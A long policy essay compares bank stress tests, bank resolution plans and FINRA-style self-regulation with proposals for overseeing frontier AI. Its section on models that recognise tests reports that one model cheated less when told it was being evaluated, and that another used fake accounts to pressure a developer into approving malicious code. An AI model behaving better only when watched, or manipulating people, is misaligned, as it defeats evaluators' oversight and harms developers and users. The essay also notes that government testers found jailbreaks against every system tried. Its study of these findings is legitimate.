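To pass, a bank needed common equity of at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and capital under a broader definition of at least 6 percent. Nine banks passed. The other ten were $185 billion short, almost all of it in common equity. By the time supervisors published the results in May, asset sales, the restructuring of existing capital and better earnings had reduced the gap to $75 billion. The ten had a month to write a plan and until November to carry it out. By then they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of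 Dallas (2009).

Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank secret, because bad news can start a run. In the 2009 stress tests, they published results for each bank. The law professor Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft Research, explains that they could do this because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalize any bank that failed to raise enough money privately. Judge thinks regulators would otherwise have been reluctant to run a rigorous test in public.

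Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time, later described the test as a turning point in the crisis. Donald Morgan and other economists at the New York Fed found that bank share prices moved unusually when the results came out. Investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but they learned from the results how large the shortfalls were.

It is harder to say how much of the recovery was due to the test. The government was also guaranteeing new bank debt, and the recession ended that June. The test's scenario wasn't especially harsh on unemployment. It assumed an average of 8.9 percent in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3 percent, though house prices held up much better than it assumed. Some of the calm probably came from the public money itself, which lenders could take as a sign that the government would not let these 19 banks collapse.

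### European banks that passed and then failed

European regulators published their own results in July 2010. Seven of the 91 banks tested failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later the Irish government had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks.

The next year's test was stricter, but the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily, then needed a rescue within three months. Bankia, a large Spanish lender, also passed, and the government took it over in May 2012.

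The 2010 test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading but not on the much larger amounts they planned to keep, because officials did not want to suggest that a European government might default. Greece defaulted in 2012. Dexia's trouble came partly from its reliance on short-term loans, which lenders stopped renewing. The test did not cover this risk because it measured capital rather than cash.

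National supervisors also did much of the testing, and some had reason to protect their own banks. Europe had no common fund to recapitalize a bank that failed the test. If Judge is right that such money is important, officials had a strong motive not to examine banks too closely.

The European Central Bank ran the 2014 test in the euro area. It first had inspectors check what the banks' loans were worth, which lowered the reported value of their assets by €48 billion. It then found 25 of 130 banks short of capital by a total of €25 billion. The euro area also had a permanent rescue fund by then, so it is hard to tell whether the more independent tester or the rescue money made more difference.

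### Should banks see the test in advance?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, had to pass a stress test years before the crisis. The law required their regulator to tell them how its model worked and to keep them informed of changes. The regulator left the model's estimates of mortgage losses unchanged for years. The harshest scenario had house prices falling by 13 percent, while the actual fall was 18 percent. Both companies passed comfortably but eventually needed $191 billion of public money. Scott Frame and other economists who studied the failure thought the disclosure requirement helped explain why the regulator had let the model go out of date.

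The Fed kept many details of its models secret to avoid this kind of problem, but its scenarios still became predictable. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in all five from 2022 to 2026. None of the main scenarios before 2023 included the sharp rise in interest rates that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank that year.

A bank that knows the stress test's model can choose its holdings to lower its projected losses. Suppose the model projects losses of 10 percent on office loans and 4 percent on loans to investment funds. By moving $10 billion from office loans to fund loans, the bank reduces its projected losses by $600 million, whether or not the fund loans are safer. If all the large banks do this, they will share a new exposure that the model measures poorly.

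Banks have a reasonable case for openness too. A stress test result can change a large bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars, and a bank can't plan well if the requirement jumps every year for reasons it can't see. Outsiders may also find mistakes in the models if the Fed publishes them. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed, arguing that it should have to publish its scenarios and take public comment, as American agencies generally do with rules.

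The Fed had already said it would change its stress test. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment. In February 2026 it froze the capital buffers of the 32 banks in that year's test until 2027 so it could correct the models first (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The main opponent of these changes is Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was at the Treasury during the 2009 test. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that they would let banks game the test and turn it into "an ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". He voted against the freeze in February. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he also objected to changes in the 2026 models that made the test milder.

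In that June's test, the banks' combined capital fell less than in any other since the Fed redesigned the program in 2020, as Campbell reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). If Barr is right about the models, this could mean that the banks were safer, the test was easier, or both.

On September 30 the Fed adopted the main reforms by six votes to one, with Barr against (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). It will take comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will average two years of results, which would delay part of the increase in required capital for a bank that quickly became riskier. If the bank's projected capital decline increased from 3 to 5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its buffer would at first reflect the average of 4 percent.

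*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Fed expects changes to its stress tests to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering the total. Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of a sudden market shock, and the larger loss will count. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, calls the tests an "increasingly hollow exercise" and thinks the Fed should use them to look for weaknesses instead of setting capital requirements.

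The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of secrecy. A regulator could publish its models so that people can check them, but record each bank's books before revealing the year's scenario. That would prevent last-minute changes to the books, though banks could still gradually take on more of the risks that the models underestimate. The regulator would therefore also have to vary the scenarios more than the Fed has and keep the power to change a model quickly.

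### Living wills and Credit Suisse

No practical stress test would prevent every bank failure, because a bank with enough capital to survive anything could hardly afford to lend. When Lehman Brothers failed, its businesses in different countries went into separate bankruptcy proceedings, and some customers waited years to recover their money. Large banks now have to plan for their own failure.

A resolution plan identifies the services that must continue, such as payments and access to deposits, and the businesses that could be sold or closed. It estimates how much cash each part of the bank would need during the resolution. It also has to ensure that staff, computer systems and suppliers' contracts remain available to the parts that survive. American regulators can reject an inadequate plan, as they did with five large banks in 2016. When Wells Fargo's second attempt was still inadequate,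 they restricted its expansion.

The largest banks must also issue bonds whose holders take losses if the bank fails, which is called a bail-in. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has $10 billion of capital and $8 billion of these bonds, and loses $12 billion. The shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $2 billion. The authorities turn the other $6 billion of bonds into shares, so the bank can keep operating with new owners and $6 billion of capital.

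Regulators had designed this system for banks like Credit Suisse. At the end of 2022, the bank had a core capital ratio of 14.1 percent, far above the minimum, but its customers had lost trust in it after years of scandals and losses. They withdrew well over 100 billion francs in the last three months of that year. In March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, they began another run.

The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse that would have eliminated the shareholders' equity and converted tens of billions of francs of bonds into shares. Instead, on Sunday, March 19, they arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, using an emergency decree to bypass a shareholder vote. They also wrote 16 billion francs of its bonds down to zero. The central bank offered very large loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses.

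Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board concluded in a review later that year that the plan could have worked. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because no authority had ever tried a bail-in on such a large global bank. The takeover stopped the run, and UBS ended the government guarantee that August without using it. But Switzerland now has a single giant bank, with assets about twice the country's yearly output, that would be even harder to wind down.

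Having a plan may still have helped, because it gave officials an alternative if the talks with UBS failed. But during the panic, they were not confident enough in the plan to choose it over a merger.

### What AI evaluations lack

AI developers and governments already run tests a little like bank stress tests. They ask a model to help with a cyberattack, or put it in a situation where it could deceive its developer, and record what it does. But hardly any of these tests combine a fixed scenario, a pass mark, a required response and an independent tester, as a bank stress test does.

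Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the more thorough examples of an AI company assessing its own risks. The company chooses the threats, presents the evidence and reaches the overall judgment. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. This process is closer to the stress tests that banks run on themselves, which supervisors use mainly to judge how well a bank manages its risks.

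Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI systems, and it doesn't depend on developers for its income. But its test results don't trigger any action. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

That report contains a measurement that could become a pass mark. AISI's testers timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. A regulator could fix the scenario (say, ten skilled attackers with a month) and require every developer's safeguards to withstand it. Testing all the developers at once,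 as supervisors did with the 19 banks, would also reveal weaknesses that their models share.

The further a bank falls short, the less freedom it has to pay dividends. AI regulators could use a similar scale. A model that narrowly failed might have to run without access to the internet or to a company's internal systems until its developer fixed the problem, and only a bad failure would keep it off the market. Small penalties are easier to impose than a ban, and developers would have less reason to dispute every result.

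A pass mark would be harder to justify for AI models than for banks. A bank's capital after the scenario is measured in dollars, and the 4 percent pass mark was a judgment about how much was enough. No one has shown how many hours of resistance to attack would make the chance of catastrophe acceptable. Developers may also train their models on a test they know in advance. Similarly, before 2008, rating agencies helped banks design the mortgage securities that the agencies later graded, which helps explain why so many got the top grade.

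AI also has no equivalent of the Treasury's $700 billion. Officials who found a serious flaw in a model that hospitals and banks were using would have to choose between leaving it in service and causing widespread disruption. If Judge's argument carries over, they would be tempted to design tests that didn't find such flaws. A safe way to withdraw a model is therefore important even if nobody uses it, because it lets officials test strictly.

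### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a bank, which has to be told about a stress test, an AI model can often infer that it is being tested from details such as company files that look too tidy or a chance to cheat that is too convenient. AISI found that the unreleased models it tested now often recognize tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening.

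A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. On these numbers, though, someone who tested the model only with that line would underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

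Anthropic has looked inside its models during automated safety audits for signs that they recognize they are being tested. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how, or how much, the model's behavior changed as a result.

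Good results in a stress test can be hard to interpret because the AI model may have realized it was being tested. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realized they were being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

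When a bank adjusts its books to suit a known stress-test scenario, the change can still make it safer. If it sells its office loans before the test, it would lose less if office prices crashed. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may not have changed at all, and could go back to cheating in its next real task. Keeping the scenario secret also works better on banks, since it prevents them from preparing for that particular recession, while a model can detect that it is being tested even if the test is new to it.

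Evaluators can measure part of the problem by running each test with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did. Similar results make the test more informative, though a model might recognize both versions as tests. Evaluators can also check samples of what the model did for real users, which is closer to inspecting a bank's actual loans. These checks catch misbehavior only after it has happened, and private data makes them harder. But a regulator that required both methods would at least find out when models that test well had started to behave worse in real use.

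### If a widely used model has to go

A developer might have to withdraw a model because a test or an accident had revealed a dangerous flaw, or because the company had run out of money. A failure plan would need to cover both cases. In a bankruptcy, it would aim to keep the model running for the people who depend on it, much as a bank's plan keeps payments going, but if the model has a dangerous flaw, the service may have to stop.

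The plan would start with a list of the users who could not work without the model. The developer may not know who they are, since many reach it through a cloud provider or another company's software. European rules already make financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, and governments could ask the same of hospitals and power companies.

If a large AI developer failed, its competitors might not be able to take over its work. Suppose the developer handled 40 percent of all AI requests, and its competitors, which handled the other 60 percent, could each increase their volume by a fifth. Together they could absorb 12 percent of all requests, so 28 percent would go unanswered. Someone would have to decide in advance that an emergency room gets capacity before a company that writes advertisements.

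The best replacement would often be an earlier version of the same model. It could run on the same computers, and customers' software would probably still work with it. The developer would have to keep that version ready and keep testing it, because it may share the new model's flaw. An earlier version would not help against an attack that worked on every version.

In a bankruptcy, the model's weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. The plan should specify who may buy them and who will guard them in the meantime. It also needs money that creditors can't claim. If the models cost $1 billion a month to run, withdrawing them over three months would take $3 billion, plus the pay of the security and safety staff, who might otherwise be the first to leave.

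Like the sale of Credit Suisse, a takeover by a competitor would be tempting because it would be quick and customers would keep their service. But it would leave even more of the economy dependent on one company, and a change of owner would not fix a dangerous model. Regulators could make a takeover less tempting by requiring each developer to show in advance that its main customers could move to several different suppliers.

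The Swiss authorities had a weekend to act. A developer might have only minutes to stop a model that was attacking other companies' computers, so its plan should authorize particular employees to disconnect the model from the internet without waiting for the board or a regulator. Such a plan cannot work for a model with published weights.

Developers and their customers could also rehearse their plans for failure. With a hospital's agreement, a developer could switch it to the fallback model for an hour on a quiet night and find out which systems stopped working. This kind of rehearsal is hard to do with a bank, because no regulator can convert a healthy bank's bonds into shares as a test.

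## Industry bodies under government supervision

Certification, incident reports and stress tests all need people who understand the technology well enough to judge it. For advanced AI, most of those people work for the developers. US financial regulation has long used the industry's own staff and money through self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. In 2026 Google and the US Treasury Secretary backed a similar body for AI.

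### How FINRA regulates brokers

The best-known self-regulatory organization (SRO) is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. By its own count, FINRA oversees more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas.

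FINRA makes and enforces a rule roughly like this:

1. Its staff draft the rule and its board approves it. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major one needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.
3. FINRA's examiners check whether firms are following the rule.
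4. If a firm has broken it, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers, or suspend or expel it.
5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

A broker expelled from FINRA usually goes out of business, so FINRA has much more power than an ordinary trade association. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

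### How the SEC's control grew

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. These brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm.

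Self-regulation often served exchange members better than their customers. The New York Stock Exchange made its members charge fixed minimum commissions, so investors couldn't get a lower rate from another member. In the late 1960s, brokers took on more trades than their clerks could process, and more than a hundred firms failed or had to merge.

The SEC abolished fixed commissions in May 1975, and a month later Congress gave the agency much more power over the self-regulatory organizations (SROs). More SRO rules now needed SEC approval, and the agency could rewrite those rules, review the penalties SROs imposed, and enforce the law directly against their members.

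These powers didn't prevent another scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, a market that the NASD owned. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. The SEC found that the NASD had failed to police its dealers and required changes, including board seats for the public.

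An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls this growth of SEC control "federalization" but accepts that some of it was justified. Congress took 41 years to give the SEC the powers it added in 1975. The supervisor of an AI industry body could have those powers from the start.

### From an April article to a stalled order

Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. It would build on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that includes most leading developers. Congress would make membership compulsory and assign a government agency to supervise the Forum.

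Meanwhile, the government was improvising. In early June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary federal review of advanced models before release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, a model it had just released. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

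That same month, Google published a plan for a body modeled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

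On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering such a regulator (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among the idea's supporters.

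The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order circulated inside the administration but had stalled by late August. On September 29, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary standards instead (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

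DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that in October a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers. By early December, no order or law had created a self-regulatory organization. The three main bills in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

### Thomas's design

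Under the plan Thomas had worked out by July, every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join the industry body. The supervisor would set this threshold, because existing members would have an interest in where it was set.

| | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,200 firms | Perhaps a dozen developers |
| Supervisor | SEC | A new agency in the Commerce Department |
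| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Two or three more independent governors than industry ones |
| Funding | Industry fees | A levy on companies that provide computing power |
| What examiners check | Brokers' conduct and records | A model's training, testing and use, including use inside the company |

The supervisor would develop from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that already evaluates models. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the board of the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for independence. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

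A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect. But on a board like FINRA's, any five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate, so someone known for being hard on developers might never get a seat.

The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the proposal was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the SRO working, since developers would prefer to draft the rules themselves. These powers would leave the board only partly independent, because a president who couldn't fire its members could still have the supervisor reject every new rule they proposed.

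A model would have to pass safety evaluations before its developer could use it, even internally. The self-regulatory organization would handle most violations through settlements, extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would take the cases that called for large fines or the suspension of a model already in use. A developer could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

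Each developer would appoint safety officers, who could warn the SRO's board directly about new dangers. The officers might need a license from the SRO to sign off on tests. If they could take that license to another employer, they might find it easier to report bad news than Boeing's employees did on the 737 MAX.

Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A staff of 300 at that rate would cost $300 million a year. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing power, a 0.1 percent levy would cover that cost. Because the levy would fall on all users of American computing providers, the SRO would depend less on any one developer than if it charged its members directly.

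A full version of a government-supervised industry body needs a law. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to let developers cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the resulting standards.

### Steele's objection

Graham Steele, the Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions from 2021 to 2024, is now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), he accepts a limited role for self-regulatory organizations, arguing that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in Roosevelt Institute, *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026) but never a substitute for one. The danger is that new rules will lock in a system that benefits a few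 established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The 2008 crisis supports much of this. FINRA supervised brokers but had no authority over an entire group like Lehman Brothers. The SEC had supervised the five largest investment banks since 2004 through a voluntary program. By late September 2008, one of the five was bankrupt and two had agreed to sell themselves to other banks. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and closed the program.

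That experience counts most heavily against voluntary schemes like the September accord. Thomas's version would make membership compulsory and allow the supervisor to act alone. But it would cover only catastrophic risks, and Thomas does not expect it to deal with lost jobs or copyright. Other agencies would still have to regulate the banks and hospitals that use AI, which is close to Steele's position.

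Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the Roosevelt Institute, is more hostile to the idea in *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026). She wants public oversight of AI, with workers and civil society taking part. Independent governors could include such people, but developers on the board would help choose them.

### The constitutional objection

Congress generally can't give a private body power to coerce others unless public officials keep the final say. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a law that let a private authority write rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

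FINRA has faced a similar challenge over its attempt to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process. In 2024 an appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case.

The Cato Institute article argues that this creates a dilemma for an AI SRO. Courts may strike down its powers if its supervisor is weak, but strong supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that people wanted to avoid, and gradually turns the SRO into a federal agency. A body that could keep a model off the market would attract especially close supervision, because billions of dollars might depend on its decision.

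The article instead proposes several smaller private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set minimum standards for all the bodies, so that developers would gain little by choosing the most lenient one. The private bodies would develop tests and run audits. Either a federal agency would decide whether to fine a developer or block a model, or a private body would decide and the agency would promptly review the decision before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews.

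Placing each industry body under an existing agency would give it a supervisor that knows its subject. But it isn't obvious which agency should handle a model that escapes its developer's control. A general-purpose model would also need approval from several bodies. If four bodies each independently finished on time in 90 percent of cases, all four would finish on time in only 66 percent.

Thomas and the Cato Institute article would both have private experts do the testing and government officials make or review the most serious decisions. The article's point about coercion seems right for emergencies. An order to disconnect a dangerous model may need to take effect within minutes, so it should come from an agency with clear authority. Neither the constitutional problem nor this solution requires splitting the technical work among several bodies.

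### Capture, speed, pay and expertise

Critics worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Thomas thinks developers would want the SRO to be strict with their rivals, because any given rule costs some of them more than others. That rivalry should help when one developer cheats, but not when all of them would profit from a weak rule, as the Nasdaq dealers did from wide price gaps. Developers would all profit from weak rules on harms to strangers, because none of them pays for those harms. A dozen developers could also coordinate more easily than 3,200 brokers, though outsiders could watch them more easily too.

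Industry bodies can be strict when members expect to suffer for each other's failures. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant. The grades affect what operators pay for insurance, and government inspectors also inspect the plants. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* proposed similar industry-wide self-regulation to prevent financial crises. An AI body would be more likely to work if each member had to help pay for other members' accidents, as nuclear operators do.

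To avoid the conflict of interest that rating agencies had, the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral, non-industry money fund the work of defining what "safe" means, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This would be a better safeguard than Thomas's levy alone, because the levy protects the self-regulatory organization from financial pressure but still lets developers' staff help draft the rules.

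A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would probably act faster than Congress. FINRA can still make minor rule changes immediately, even after decades of increasing federal control. Major rules take a few months, which is slow for AI, but an SRO could update its tests through the faster process for minor changes. Blocking a model would take longer if the developer appealed, regardless of who the regulator was.

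The strongest argument for an SRO is probably pay. Most federal civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000, a fifth of Thomas's $1 million benchmark. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues for an AI body on grounds of funding, pay and speed. A year earlier, the same newspaper ran an article calling for FINRA's abolition. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same freedom but says it never has, which is only partly true. Several bank regulators get their funding from banks and set their own pay scales, though none pays an engineer close to $1 million.

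Pay alone doesn't give a regulator expertise. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that existing government systems can't detect the main risks or judge developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). An SRO could borrow developers' staff, as Thomas proposes, but its examiners would also need guaranteed access to models, which developers today grant at their own discretion. Some examination results would be military secrets, and the SRO would become a major target for foreign spies, two problems FINRA has no experience with.

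Some people would prefer other institutions to a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Gadinis (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026) wants independent standard-setting and auditing without a regulator under White House control. Ramzanali and Lenhart (*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency. They think governments have relied for too long on laws written for other industries. If Congress were willing to pay such an agency's staff well, much of the case for an SRO would disappear.

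### Foreign models and published weights

Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the SRO's rules without giving them a vote. A Chinese company, for example, could hardly help test an American model's hacking abilities, since its staff couldn't get security clearances. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified the American version.

For models with published weights, the duty would fall on whoever uses them in the United States. The supervisor would test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model in ways that weakened its safeguards. This would reach most businesses, which Thomas says account for most use and much of the risk, but it would not reach criminals.

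### What makes other countries comply

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards for aviation. Members agree to recognize each other's certificates for aircraft and crews that meet those standards. ICAO audits each country's regulator to check for adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines, and it publishes the results.

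ICAO can't fine a country or ground its planes, but other countries can bar its airlines. In 2015 ICAO warned that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand replaced its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

Banking has no treaty equivalent to aviation's. Experts from the Basel Committee's member countries review how well each other's laws match the committee's standards and publish a grade. In 2014, reviewers rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU faced no penalty and kept some of the non-compliant rules for years. By the end of 2025, the United States had still not adopted the final part of Basel III, which the committee agreed in 2017.

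Control over access to markets gives bank regulators some extra leverage. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International divided its business among countries so that no regulator saw all of it, and it collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud. Congress then required foreign banks that wanted to open American branches to show that a regulator in their home country supervised the whole group.

An AI oversight system modeled on ICAO would need agreed minimum tests, a competent regulator in every country with a frontier developer, and auditors to check those regulators. Countries would also have to refuse models from countries that failed these audits. Google's long-term plan is similar in that each country would test its own developers' models and recognize approvals from others. The auditors could examine a regulator's staff, powers and records without seeing a model's weights or the results of secret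 weapons tests, but their audits couldn't show that a particular model is safe.

A Basel-style committee would be easier to start, because a few regulators could set one up without a treaty. They would need AI measurements that are comparable across countries, which don't yet exist, and national legislatures willing to adopt the standards they agreed on. American allies would probably want their own regulators on the committee, since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, they would be reluctant to accept standards from a US industry-funded body.

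Aviation safety and financial regulation can both tolerate a few countries that don't comply, because others can turn away an unsafe airline or a badly supervised bank. They can't keep out a published AI model, so an agreement on such models would have to include every country whose developers could build one.

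## What a severe accident does to the use of a technology

In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, warned that commercial pressure to release AI products had made a Hindenburg-style disaster a real risk. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, and Wooldridge said this ended the world's interest in airships. He could imagine a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered hack that grounded airlines worldwide, or an AI blunder that brought down a major company. He thought the disaster could happen in almost any industry because businesses have built AI into so many systems.

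If Wooldridge is right, AI companies have a selfish reason to want strict rules. But few accidents have done to a technology what the *Hindenburg* fire supposedly did to airships:

| Accident | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|
| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | About 1,000 people crossed the North Atlantic on it in 1936 | No paying passengers after May 1937 |
| Comet jet crashes, 1954 | 31 million airline passengers worldwide in 1950 | 68 million in 1955, 106 million in 1960 |
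| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 276 billion kilowatt-hours of US nuclear power in 1978 | 251 billion in 1980, 577 billion in 1990 |
| September 11, 2001 | 666 million passengers on US airlines in 2000 | About 613 million in 2002, 703 million in 2004 |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 889 million passengers on US airlines in 2018 | 926 million in 2019 |
| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | Cruise had about 400 driverless cars; its rival Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week | Cruise closed; Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week by August 2024 |

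These figures don't show what the accidents caused, because use would have changed anyway. Airships were about to face competition from airplanes, for example, and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before 1979.

### Airships and jets

The *Hindenburg* burned while landing in New Jersey on May 6, 1937, killing 35 of the 97 people aboard and a man on the ground. No paying passenger had died on a zeppelin before. The fire ended zeppelin passenger service while customers still wanted it. Travelers had booked every place on the return flight.

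The service was very small, though, at a time when ocean liners were carrying several hundred thousand people a year across the North Atlantic. Airships also had a terrible record outside the German company. Britain gave up on them after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. The US Navy lost the *Akron* in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the *Macon* in 1935.

Engineers knew they could prevent another such fire by filling airships with helium instead of hydrogen. The United States produced nearly all the world's helium, and Germany designed its next airship to use it. But Harold Ickes, the US interior secretary, blocked the sale after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The new airship flew with hydrogen and never carried paying passengers, and Germany scrapped it in 1940.

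By then Pan American was flying passengers across the Atlantic in flying boats. The crossing took about a day, compared with two or three on the *Hindenburg*, and the fare was slightly lower. Airships would probably have lost this competition within a few years even if none had burned. The accident hastened the end of a technology that was already in trouble, which makes it a weak precedent for AI.

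The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

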